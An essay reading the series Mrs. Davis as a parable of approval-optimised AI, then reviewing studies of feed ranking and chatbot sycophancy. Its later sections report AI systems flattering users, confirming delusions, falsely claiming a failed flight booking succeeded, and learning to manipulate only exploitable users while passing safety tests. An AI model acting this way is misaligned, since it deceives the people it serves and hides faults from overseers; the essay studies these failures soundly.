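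She then treats Simone's complaint that the app can satisfy people but can't care for them as the closest the series comes to a thesis. Satisfaction, she writes, costs no more than a pair of BK Knights. These sneakers come from a joke about advertising. The series opens with a bloody medieval fight over the Grail, which a later episode reveals to be a Super Bowl commercial for the shoes. According to a 2025 review on the blog BigHominid, the commercial was meant to make billions of viewers look at the Grail without knowing it. Joy similarly tries to hide mutual aid inside a chicken-wing app. In both cases someone uses a company for a higher purpose, which is odd in a story about corporate greed.

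Peacock blurred the difference between caring and satisfying when it said on its website that the app had won billions of users through "unconditional care", which Simone says it can't give. VanArendonk notices a similar awkwardness in the series itself. It's a soothing thought that people can find real meaning in something a corporation has sponsored, and she points out that corporations also pay for television.

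Her two arguments lead to different conclusions. If the trouble with the app is that a company uses it to exploit people's desires, a charity could run the same app without harm, but if the trouble is that the app can't care, the charity's version would have the same fault. The finale better supports the second argument, since no company is behind the app by the time Simone talks to it.

### "Super dumb"

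Collins, who reviewed the finale for Vulture, was delighted by Joy's remark that algorithms are "super dumb". He thought 2023 needed more of this, because business leaders were trying to convince everyone that AI could learn, grow and have experiences. He described AI as programs that plagiarise Wikipedia and draw people with 17 fingers, and said they were no more intelligent than the early video game Pong was an Olympic table-tennis champion. But he complained that the show's insights more or less ended there.

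The joke about fingers has dated, but the plot is a bigger problem for this reading. An app that can fill a field with the right pianos isn't dumb the way Pong is. It makes a stupid mistake about the sentence that states its goal, and because it's so capable in other ways, the mistake leads to a convent losing its home. Joy may also be a poor judge of how clever the app has become, since she wrote the first version ten years earlier and has long had nothing to do with it.

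Amy Welborn, a Catholic writer, draws a less comforting lesson from the same silly origin. Her review for Angelus News doesn't reveal it, but she calls it random yet "ridiculously plausible" and asks why people let such a thing shape their choices. The handbook made Collins think less of the machine, but Welborn faults people's trust in it. Her reading fits the series better, because the app's users trust it completely and never find out about the handbook. JQ makes the same point in a rant that Showmax quotes, when he asks what the code does and who wrote it and answers both times that nobody knows.

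### Could an app have written it?

The New Republic's critic starts with the real-world debate about AI in the spring of 2023. Yudkowsky had just written in Time magazine that superhuman AI, if built under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and he wanted all development to stop. The critic contrasts him with Emily Bender, a computational linguist, who says that such warnings work as advertisements, because a company that worries publicly about its product's power is also telling customers how powerful it is. Bender and her colleagues, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, would rather discuss the harm AI already does, such as the exploitation of workers and large-scale data theft.

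The critic thinks the series supports Bender's view, since it presents people as a greater concern than the machine. Bender's suspicion is reasonable when a company has something to sell, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, because he wanted the whole industry to stop. The series doesn't fully support either of them, because people do the damage, usually to earn a badge, but Simone's remedy is a complete shutdown.

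The critic objects most to how people in technology talk about art. Yudkowsky had posted that students who get ChatGPT to write their essays are showing that they can do jobs that call for mediocre essays. The critic finds contempt in this and in the wider habit of treating art as a problem to solve, and offers *Mrs. Davis* as a counterexample because it feels so new. The Ringer agreed that the app could never have created the series, and Pajiba called the finale the anti-algorithm. Some writers still discovered the series through their screens. The essayist in Reformed Journal's *The Strange Comfort of Mrs. Davis* (2023) came across the trailer while scrolling through a streaming service, and BigHominid found the series while browsing YouTube.

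In Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia*, Clayton Purdom says the show's central claim is that stories by an AI will be bad because algorithms tend toward clichés. He sees this as the reason for the Grail, the German villains and the underground resistance. He enjoys a scene in which two prisoners accuse each other of working for the app. As the twists in their captivity become more hackneyed, each man grows surer that the app has arranged them and that the other is in on it.

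This reading had particular force in May 2023, when Hollywood's writers went on strike while the series was still running. They feared, among other things, that studios would have software draft scripts and pay writers only to improve them. Purdom acknowledges that the series' creators had finished their scripts well before the strike, but he thinks they had reason to dislike the technology anyway. He borrows the phrase "boring dystopia" from the cultural critic Mark Fisher to describe the future he sees in the series, where AI neither kills nor enslaves people but coddles and bores them. He considers this the series' most original idea about AI.

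Purdom also sees a risk that viewers will wonder whether any of the plot matters if every turn is a cliché and the characters roll their eyes at it. The last two episodes address this fairly well, since Celeste's grief and Wiley's fear of dying don't depend on whether the Grail is a cliché.

The claim that no program could have written *Mrs. Davis* is mainly praise for its writers. It is little evidence of what they think of AI, and it depends on what programs could write in 2023. The writers altered the titles their program generated to make them sound less human, which they would hardly have needed to do if machine writing were always easy to recognize.

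### A god in the earpiece

Time's critic, Berman (2023), thought the series was about religion. *Damon Lindelof's Mrs. Davis Is a Wild Allegory of Faith* describes the app as a substitute for a higher power in a society that has largely given up organised religion. Berman argues that in the series, the seeming opposites of faith and science, and of magic and technology, all give people something to believe in and comfort them by confirming their prejudices. The app's lie comforted Celeste in this way because it was what she wanted to hear. Reason's *Mrs. Davis Tests the Limits of Science and Faith* adapts Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, and asks whether any sufficiently advanced algorithm will come to resemble God. *Thank the Algorithm for Mrs. Davis* asks whether turning to ChatGPT for answers is even different from turning to Jesus.

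Leah Schnelbach's essay for Reactor describes the resemblance more precisely. The app listens to people and grants their wishes, as some believers hope God will. It takes over part of their moral effort by rewarding good deeds, and it gives those rewards immediately and in public, unlike heaven. It also turns its users into a congregation that looks on outsiders with pity, contempt and suspicion. The essay compares the app's pursuit of Simone with Flannery O'Connor's novel *Wise Blood*, whose hero imagines Jesus following him from tree to tree to save him against his will. Schnelbach suspects that the app can offer Simone only instant customer satisfaction.

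Religious critics disagreed. Word on Fire, the media organisation founded by the Catholic bishop Robert Barron, condemned the app most strongly. Its *"Mrs. Davis" and Getting Off the Grid* (2023) calls the app an idol, a thing that people have made and that comes to terrorise them. The article cites Simone's insistence on calling the app "it" and the scene with Joy, whose hubris it blames for the tyranny that followed. But the app doesn't quite turn on its makers. It spares Wiley and switches itself off for Simone. The comparison works better for the users. The idols mocked in the Psalms have mouths but can't speak, so the fault lies with the people who bow to them. The app can't speak either without a phone or a human proxy.

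Nicholas Russell (2023), in *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's "Mrs. Davis"*, also writes as a Catholic, but he doesn't think the series is really about AI or the Church. He is interested in what happens to conscience when an app rewards people for being kind. Believers have to live with doubt because God is often silent, but the app always answers, so its users never have to be alone or uncertain. Russell thinks people have to exercise virtue for themselves, without technological incentives.

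One could reply that people often begin doing good for poor reasons and continue for better ones. A teenager who volunteers at a hospital to improve a university application may grow fond of the patients, and the Mother Superior defends the wings in a similar way. But this reply doesn't answer Russell's second argument, that the rules of a system are only as good as people's ability to know when not to apply them. The man who blows up the jam truck has lost that ability, or at least isn't using it. The app never had it, and treats a line from a staff handbook as a command that always applies. Russell's essay, published four weeks before the finale went online, comes closer to the handbook problem than much of the later commentary.

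The Church in the series has the same dispute. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, points out that the first pope viewers meet is an impostor. The real one is in prison for consulting the app after an unsatisfying spiritual experience, while the Mother Superior believes the app is advancing God's will. But the Sojourners critic sees Simone's marriage to Jesus as the heart of the series and thinks it keeps the jokes from becoming cynical.

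Welborn isn't convinced by that side of the story. She likes the convent but finds Jay too limited and the Virgin Mary's motives too strange. She argues that the series shows why people want the app but says little about what Jesus might offer that the app doesn't. This is a serious objection to treating the series as a contest between God and AI. Simone visits Jay whenever she needs advice or comfort, and he feeds her, so for most of the season her religion looks much like a better version of the app. The series only begins to answer Welborn when Simone gives up those visits, halfway through the last episode.

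Mulderig found the theology deeply flawed and the series in questionable taste, although he didn't think it was anti-religious. He also objected to the gore in the opening sword fight, which turns out to be a sneaker commercial. But Johnston, a lapsed Catholic, writes in *I Thought I Was Done With Catholicism. Then I Watched Mrs. Davis* that the series reminded her of the joys of a faith she had cast aside.

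### The case for liking the app

Some critics didn't think the app was the villain. The Mary Sue's critic first describes the sinister signs, including expiration dates that resemble the Mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation, but notes that the app also leads Simone to the Grail and gives Wiley back his will to live. The critic concludes that the series reconciles Simone, a nun, with the app. Queer Horror Movies' reviewer points out that Joy designed the app to help people and suggests that Simone calls it evil largely because she never recovered from her father's death.

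In a post titled *Mrs. Davis* on the religion site Patheos, a scholar of religion writes that the app has taken over the world by giving people what they want, rather than enslaving them as a dictator would. The scholar admits that many of the app's quests are meaningless, but says others push people to exercise or help their neighbours. The scholar thinks the most important question is whether the world is better with or without the app, and invites readers to answer it.

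FilmHounds' critic finds it frightening that an AI gives people tasks, when people should be giving tasks to the AI. The critic still calls the series hopeful, because people can decide how to deal with a force that may be good, bad or both. Schnelbach likewise thinks that technology is what people make of it, though this is harder to believe of an app that can take away a convent than of a tool.

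The app's warmest welcome came from a North Dakota newspaper columnist who had seen only a few episodes. In *Learning to love Roko's Basilisk* (Minot Daily News, 2023), he admits that a world under an unaccountable machine sounds hellish, but argues that people have made such a mess of politics that he can't see how it would be much worse. He believes the app has made governments unnecessary, though the series still has a prime minister of Spain. His best objection is that any AI extends its creator's biases and miscalculations. The finale supports this objection, since the decisive miscalculation is one forgotten page.

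### Questions without answers

Several critics complained that the series raises more ideas than it can work through. Tallerico said it tends to raise an idea and then drift to the next, like an AI so full of code that it glitches. He wasn't sure the creators knew the answers, but he was glad they were asking the questions. Berman, by contrast, found the show's final verdict on technology as a god "thuddingly obvious".

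They can both be right, because they are addressing different questions. The series leaves little doubt that people shouldn't worship an app, but it hardly addresses what they should do if that app may also be feeding the hungry.

Hernandez gave a reason for this before the release. Bullard reports in *Can AI be evil?* that she told a festival panel audience the writers had to present the question of whether AI is good or bad through Simone's eyes. Simone is a good heroine, but her perspective makes the debate lopsided, because she has a convent, a family and a husband who is Jesus, and so needs the app less than almost anyone. Someone whose village had food for the first time because of the app would have been a harder opponent for her than the app itself, but no such person appears. Pajiba's critic loves the series partly because it doesn't try to answer big philosophical questions. That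 describes the tone fairly, but Simone does answer one of those questions for several billion people.

### Who is the joke on?

If *Mrs. Davis* is a satire on companies that use algorithms to sell things, as Lindelof's remarks suggest, the plot lets them off lightly. He kept returning to data mining, advertising, disinformation and screen addiction in his interview with the Los Angeles Times. Somebody usually gains from each of these. A platform, for example, can sell more advertisements the longer people stare at their screens. The app in the series has more data about people than any platform, but the series doesn't show anyone buying it. TVLine says the rejected app went on to rule more than half the population, but nobody at Buffalo Wild Wings profits from it.

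This undercuts the readings that put corporate greed at the centre. VanArendonk's comparison with *Soylent Green* works only if a company is harvesting people. The warning on Word on Fire, that social media make people serve the economic and political interests of others, applies only if the app serves such interests. The real chain seems to have enjoyed the portrayal, so the satire probably wasn't very biting. Its chief marketing officer told Vulture they hoped fans would keep earning their wings on the company's own app.

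That app rewards people for betting on sports, while Joy's fictional app was at least meant to get people to help each other. Vulture's writer finds the contrast bitterly funny, and it shows more about how companies use rewards than the finale does.

Another way to read the missing owner is that the app has outlived its purpose. The chain wanted satisfied customers so that they would come back and buy more wings. Without the wings there is no reason to satisfy them, but the app goes on doing it. It is much like a loyalty scheme that keeps giving people points for walking to a shop after the shop has gone bankrupt. Thousands of people still walk there every morning and go home pleased with their points, and there is no shopkeeper left to blame or appeal to.

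The lack of an owner makes the series weaker as satire of companies but stronger as satire of the measure they use, customer satisfaction. A greedy owner would have given viewers someone to hate and let them believe that honest managers would fix everything. Without one, it is plainer that "100 percent customer satisfaction" is a strange thing to want for the human race, whoever is in charge. Some of this is surely deliberate, since Harris told Screen Rant that the Buffalo Wild Wings origin was already "baked in" when he received the material. It's less clear that the writers thought about the missing owner, because Lindelof still talks as though the app had been a success for some company.

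This sharper joke could mislead viewers into thinking that algorithms just happen to people, like weather. Real feeds have owners, who choose what to measure and can choose differently. The same Vulture article says the app became addictive, "as all social media is designed to be", but in the series nobody designed it to be addictive.

### Is it a parable of alignment?

The word "alignment" hardly appears in criticism of the series. The New Republic's critic uses it only for the plan that Yudkowsky wanted before any AI development resumed, and for *The Terminator*, which the critic says raises exactly the same concerns about alignment as Yudkowsky does. The comparison isn't quite right, because the film's military computer decides that all people are a threat and sets out to exterminate them. Yudkowsky fears that a powerful machine pursuing some other goal might kill people without hostility,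 simply because they were in the way. *Mrs. Davis* is closer to his idea, because the app wrecks a convent without any ill will towards nuns, but it's much further from his forecast, because humanity survives and even misses the app.

The columnist in Minot Daily News also refers to the same circle of thinkers. His column takes its title from Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early writing on alignment appeared. It imagines a benevolent future AI that tortures simulated copies of everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. The thought experiment has little to do with the series. The app does punish resistance in a way, by taking Simone's home, but it seeks her cooperation and ends up obeying her.

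The creators didn't present the series as a parable of alignment either. The studio described it as an exploration of faith versus technology, and Hernandez spoke of starting a discussion. The creators came closest when Lindelof talked about YouTube at a panel that Bullard reported on. He said its algorithm can't tell what is in a video, only which signs mean that someone will keep watching, so it doesn't take into account whether the videos are leading them down a rabbit hole. He said people would probably like it to suggest going outside after seven hours of watching, but "that's not what they're designed to do."

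This is a good account of a stand-in measure, and it's part of what researchers mean by the alignment problem, although Lindelof didn't use the term. His diagnosis differed from theirs, though. He said that AIs undeniably do evil things, that humans program them, and that humans are "primarily evil, I think". An alignment researcher would say that well-meaning people can get the same result, and his own finale supports that view, since Joy wanted nothing but kindness and still left the fatal line in the code.

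So the alignment reading is an interpretation. The slogan supports it, as do Joy's talk of "gaming" and Simone's distinction between satisfying people and caring for them. The scholar on Patheos noticed the related difference between happiness and customer satisfaction without using any theory of AI. The reading is much less useful for the rest of the series, since it doesn't explain Simone's marriage and explains very little about Montgomery's piano or the whale. The faith that people place in things that comfort them covers more scenes, but alignment explains the app's behaviour more exactly than any of the other readings do.

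BigHominid came closest to an alignment reading, in May 2025. The post describes the app as applying "a kind of stupid literalism" to its task, and supposes that the app invented the quest to escape an obligation it had found impossible. It then objects that the series never explains why mere code would feel an urge to shirk, but a program could shirk without feeling anything. If it loses points for every unmet requirement, it can gain by meeting the requirement or by getting rid of it, and it may have no reason to prefer meeting it.

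*Giving AI a voice* (2025), a paper on how AI thinks it should be treated, includes an exchange in which ChatGPT comments on the app's shutdown. The chatbot called it "the ultimate form of autonomy" and asked whether an AI has a right to end its own existence. That description is partly right, since the app sets the terms of its own shutdown, but it stops because Simone asked it to. The conversation was also already about AI rights, which probably steered ChatGPT's answer. The exchange is about what people owe the machine, which reverses the usual concern of alignment.

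*Mrs. Davis*, a personal review written after about three years of chatbot services, focuses more on what people stop doing for themselves. The reviewer had once thought the app was less an AI than a souped-up voice assistant, but then companies began selling souped-up voice assistants as AI. He compares the app's users to programmers who let a chatbot write their code. They believe the chatbot when it reports that the code has passed its tests, though it may have produced the report only because reports usually look like that. He asks where using technology ends and handing over one's thinking begins. Better alignment would answer only part of that question. If the app had never lied, its users would have had even less reason to check what it told them, and they would have been just as lost when their screens went blank.

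## Do real feeds and chatbots behave like the app?

The app lies to Celeste to please her. Researchers can look for the same fault in real systems by comparing what a company trains its software to increase, such as replies or thumbs-up, with what users say they want and what they do afterwards. Much of the detailed evidence on feeds comes from X, formerly Twitter, where outsiders have been able to collect both ranked and unranked feeds from the same person.

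### What people engage with and what they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

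The newest-first feed is a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in any order, so the ranking accounts only for the additional anger compared with the newest-first feed.

| What the researchers measured | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
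| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations would mean a ranked tweet was angrier than a newest-first tweet about 63 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. These effects are therefore moderate at most. The ranked feed also made people slightly happier as well as angrier.

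The last two rows matter most for the parable. People liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, so a company can learn something from engagement about what people want. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so more time on the site didn't mean people wanted the political tweets they got.

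One remedy is to ask people what they want and show them that. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets according to their answers and keeping the top ten. The tweets in the new feed were happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. The new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side as before. Each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Even so, a feed that gave users what they asked for could end up flattering them, much as the app does.

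### Do feeds match people's values?

Wanting to see a tweet is still a quick judgement about one tweet. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied users' more lasting values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X ranks for each user.

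They compared the two lists of values with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* values it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Suppose a woman ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and the feed favours them in the order tradition, security, caring, nature. Each value's two ranks differ by 2, so Σ*d*² is 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

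The accounts people followed posted material that matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's ranking then favoured posts that went slightly against those values, with a correlation of −0.15. The figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, so the evidence that X works against its users' values is much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

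Epstein and colleagues think replies are the reason. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that didn't. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, 7 replies would add about twice as much to the total score as 93 likes. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those too.

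This loop is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it, and the researchers call for a causal test. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 engagements by 149 people, so the finding about replies probably rests on about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own article about the research, claims that a feed drifts away from people's interests as it gets better at reading their behaviour. This goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers collected each person's feed at one point in time and couldn't have observed any drift.

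X has apparently changed the feed since then. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of infuriating posts. He said the company had recently boosted that prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, which cut those infuriating posts by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this.

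### What would an aligned feed be?

Defenders of ranking usually argue that even a flawed feed beats a random one, and the evidence is consistent with that. The figure of −0.15 describes how the ranking pushes posts from accounts people follow. Those accounts already lean towards their followers' values, so a feed could still suit its reader far better than posts drawn at random from the whole of X, even if the ranking pushes slightly against those values.

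People who work on feeds can also reply that they don't rely on engagement alone. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the prediction in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But engagement still dominates because few users answer surveys, so platforms have much more data on scrolling.

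A company that wanted an "aligned" feed would have to decide how to measure alignment, and the result would depend on the measure. X's ranking did slightly better than a newest-first feed when Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, but did badly when Epstein and colleagues compared it with a list of values, although the studies were more than a year apart. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let people set their own weights for the 19 values and re-sorted their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the order by engagement. The average correlation was 0.06 on a scale that compares posts two at a time, so about 53 pairs in 100 were in the same order in both feeds and 47 were in the opposite order.

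In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that users could shape their feeds this way. People recognised the result 72.6 per cent of the time when they had set one value, but only 61.5 per cent when they had set several. Someone who asks for more tradition, caring and excitement may not notice much difference. Such feeds could also become echo chambers. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the X study, told Stanford HAI that feeds shouldn't "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with".

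*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that bears more directly on satisfaction, in which some people got recommendations for what they actually wanted and others for what they ideally wanted. A person who gets a lurid opinion piece instead of sober reporting is more likely to read it and enjoys it more. But she feels her time was less well spent and is less inclined to pay for the service or use it again. A company that measured only her enjoyment on the day would choose the wrong recommendations even if it cared only about profit.

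Feeds can also change what people think. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at QUT, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the "For You" feed or a chronological one. The ranked feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching from it to the chronological feed produced no comparable change. Removing an influence doesn't necessarily remove its effects, so the app in *Mrs. Davis* might still affect what its users think after their screens go blank in the finale.

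### From a thumbs-up to a trained chatbot

A chatbot writes its own answers, so approval has to shape how it writes. Companies collect judgements of a model's answers from paid raters, who choose between two answers, or from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements as a score. The chatbot generates practice answers, and training makes it more likely to produce whatever the preference model scores highly.

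Training a chatbot on user approval can turn a small difference in approval into a large change in behaviour. Suppose users approve of 75 per cent of a chatbot's flattering answers and 60 per cent of its frank ones, and that it flatters people 10 per cent of the time before training. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In a standard version of this training, the chatbot scores best by multiplying its starting odds of flattery by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the gap in approval, here 0.15, and β is the strength of the penalty.

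| Strength of the penalty, β (all numbers invented) | How often the trained chatbot flatters |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.025 | 98% |

The users have the same tastes in every row, and most of them approve of frank answers, but the chatbot hardly ever gives one under the weakest penalty.

Companies mix several training signals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that training now often includes artificial examples written to fit a company's stated principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part and mostly records what people prefer in the short term. One common result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of the truth or their interests.

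### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of the model praising terrible business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and published two posts explaining what had happened.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that the answers had become supportive but insincere. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked useful. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the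 main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

The second post also explains why OpenAI released the update. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and user comparison, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release in future.

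The episode is the closest real counterpart to the app's lie. A company counted users' approval, which went up while the answers got worse. It lasted only a few days because the flattery was so blatant that users made fun of it. A slightly less enthusiastic chatbot might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### Learning whom to deceive

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had deliberately tried something similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it on the conversations that had earned especially good or bad feedback.

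In one setting, the chatbot had to book a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if they heard about it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for agreeing.

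Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made most of the users sensible. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The problem would barely show up in an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

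The obvious fixes worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but the therapy chatbot still gave harmful advice while scoring better on the standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then steered more people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect than lying.

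When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect what really produces an answer, but they resemble the app's defence of itself at the doughnut stand, and that resemblance is a reason to question the app's defence.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules by which those users gave approval. They admit that one setting, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't establish how often real training produces such behaviour, but they do show that it can arise without anyone intending it and that prior safety training doesn't reliably prevent it.

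### Advice that people like

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

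People who got flattering advice became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the quarrel. One possible reason is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often. People who were flattered also thought the advice was better, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone who feels vindicated may still apologise later. But the flattered participants had no obvious way to notice that anything was wrong, unlike readers who regret spending an hour on lurid opinion pieces.

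The largest study of what happens outside experiments is by Sharma and colleagues. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot or let it make personal decisions. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

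Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

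Usually a user proposed the false belief, the chatbot confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Some users became convinced that their families or governments were conspiring against them. Others said they were prophets or chosen ones, and Claude told them it was true. The app in *Mrs. Davis* uses the same flattery to recruit people for its quests, but Claude was only agreeing with users.

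Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of risk. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

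The thumbs ratings apply to whole conversations, and the users who give them aren't typical. Some may also like being told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues accept that this could be a lasting human preference. It isn't always harmful. Most of us, for example, are happy to let a doctor choose the antibiotic.

The clearest sign of harm is what users said later in the same conversation. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a false belief kept believing it. Like Celeste, they might well give five stars if a company surveyed them afterwards.

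### Where the parable fits

The parable is right about the basic mechanism. Training on approval can reward a pleasing falsehood, as the booking chatbot showed, and people may approve of conversations that leave them with worse judgement. Both can happen without an error like the app's misreading of a sentence about the Holy Grail.

The series also anticipated some real behavior, though it probably wasn't meant as a forecast. Some Claude users became something like the app's human proxies. They asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent the answer word for word and came back for the next line, in conversations that ran to a hundred exchanges. People in the series usually know when the app is talking to them through a proxy, but the people who received these messages probably didn't know that Claude had written them.

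### Where it doesn't fit

| In the series | In reality | Is the real case milder or worse? |
|---|---|---|
| One app serves nearly everyone | Many companies compete for users | Milder if users notice the fault, worse if they enjoy it |
| Nobody owns the app or profits from it | Companies own their systems and earn money from use | Milder because someone can repair them, worse because repairs may cost money |
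| The app obeys a line from an old handbook | Companies keep retraining on new data | Milder for old mistakes, worse for users who are easy to exploit |
| Only the app can switch itself off | Companies can withdraw a version | Milder |

Competition protects people from faults they can see. A traveller whose chatbot leaves them at the airport without a ticket will switch to another one. Competition protects people much less from flattery, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A company that trained its chatbot to be franker could lose users to a rival that didn't. The app had no rivals, so it never faced this pressure, and in that respect it is an optimistic model of real chatbots.

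Real feeds and chatbots also have owners who can fix them. X could change the weight on replies and OpenAI could restore the previous week's model, but nobody could correct Joy's code. An owner who profits from a fault, as a platform funded by advertising can, may find it and leave it alone. On balance, ownership still makes the real case milder, because users, journalists and courts have someone to put pressure on.

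Retraining means that no company has to keep using a sentence from 2013. But it also lets a system keep adapting to its users' weaknesses, which a fixed line in a handbook can't do by itself. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic released new models during that time. They couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Whatever the cause, new versions didn't make the problem go away, and this difference from the show worries me most in a product used by vulnerable people.

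The most reassuring difference is that a company can withdraw a version, as OpenAI did within days. But this only works if somebody notices the fault and users accept the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were distraught, and some said they had lost a friend. The company soon gave paying customers the old model back.
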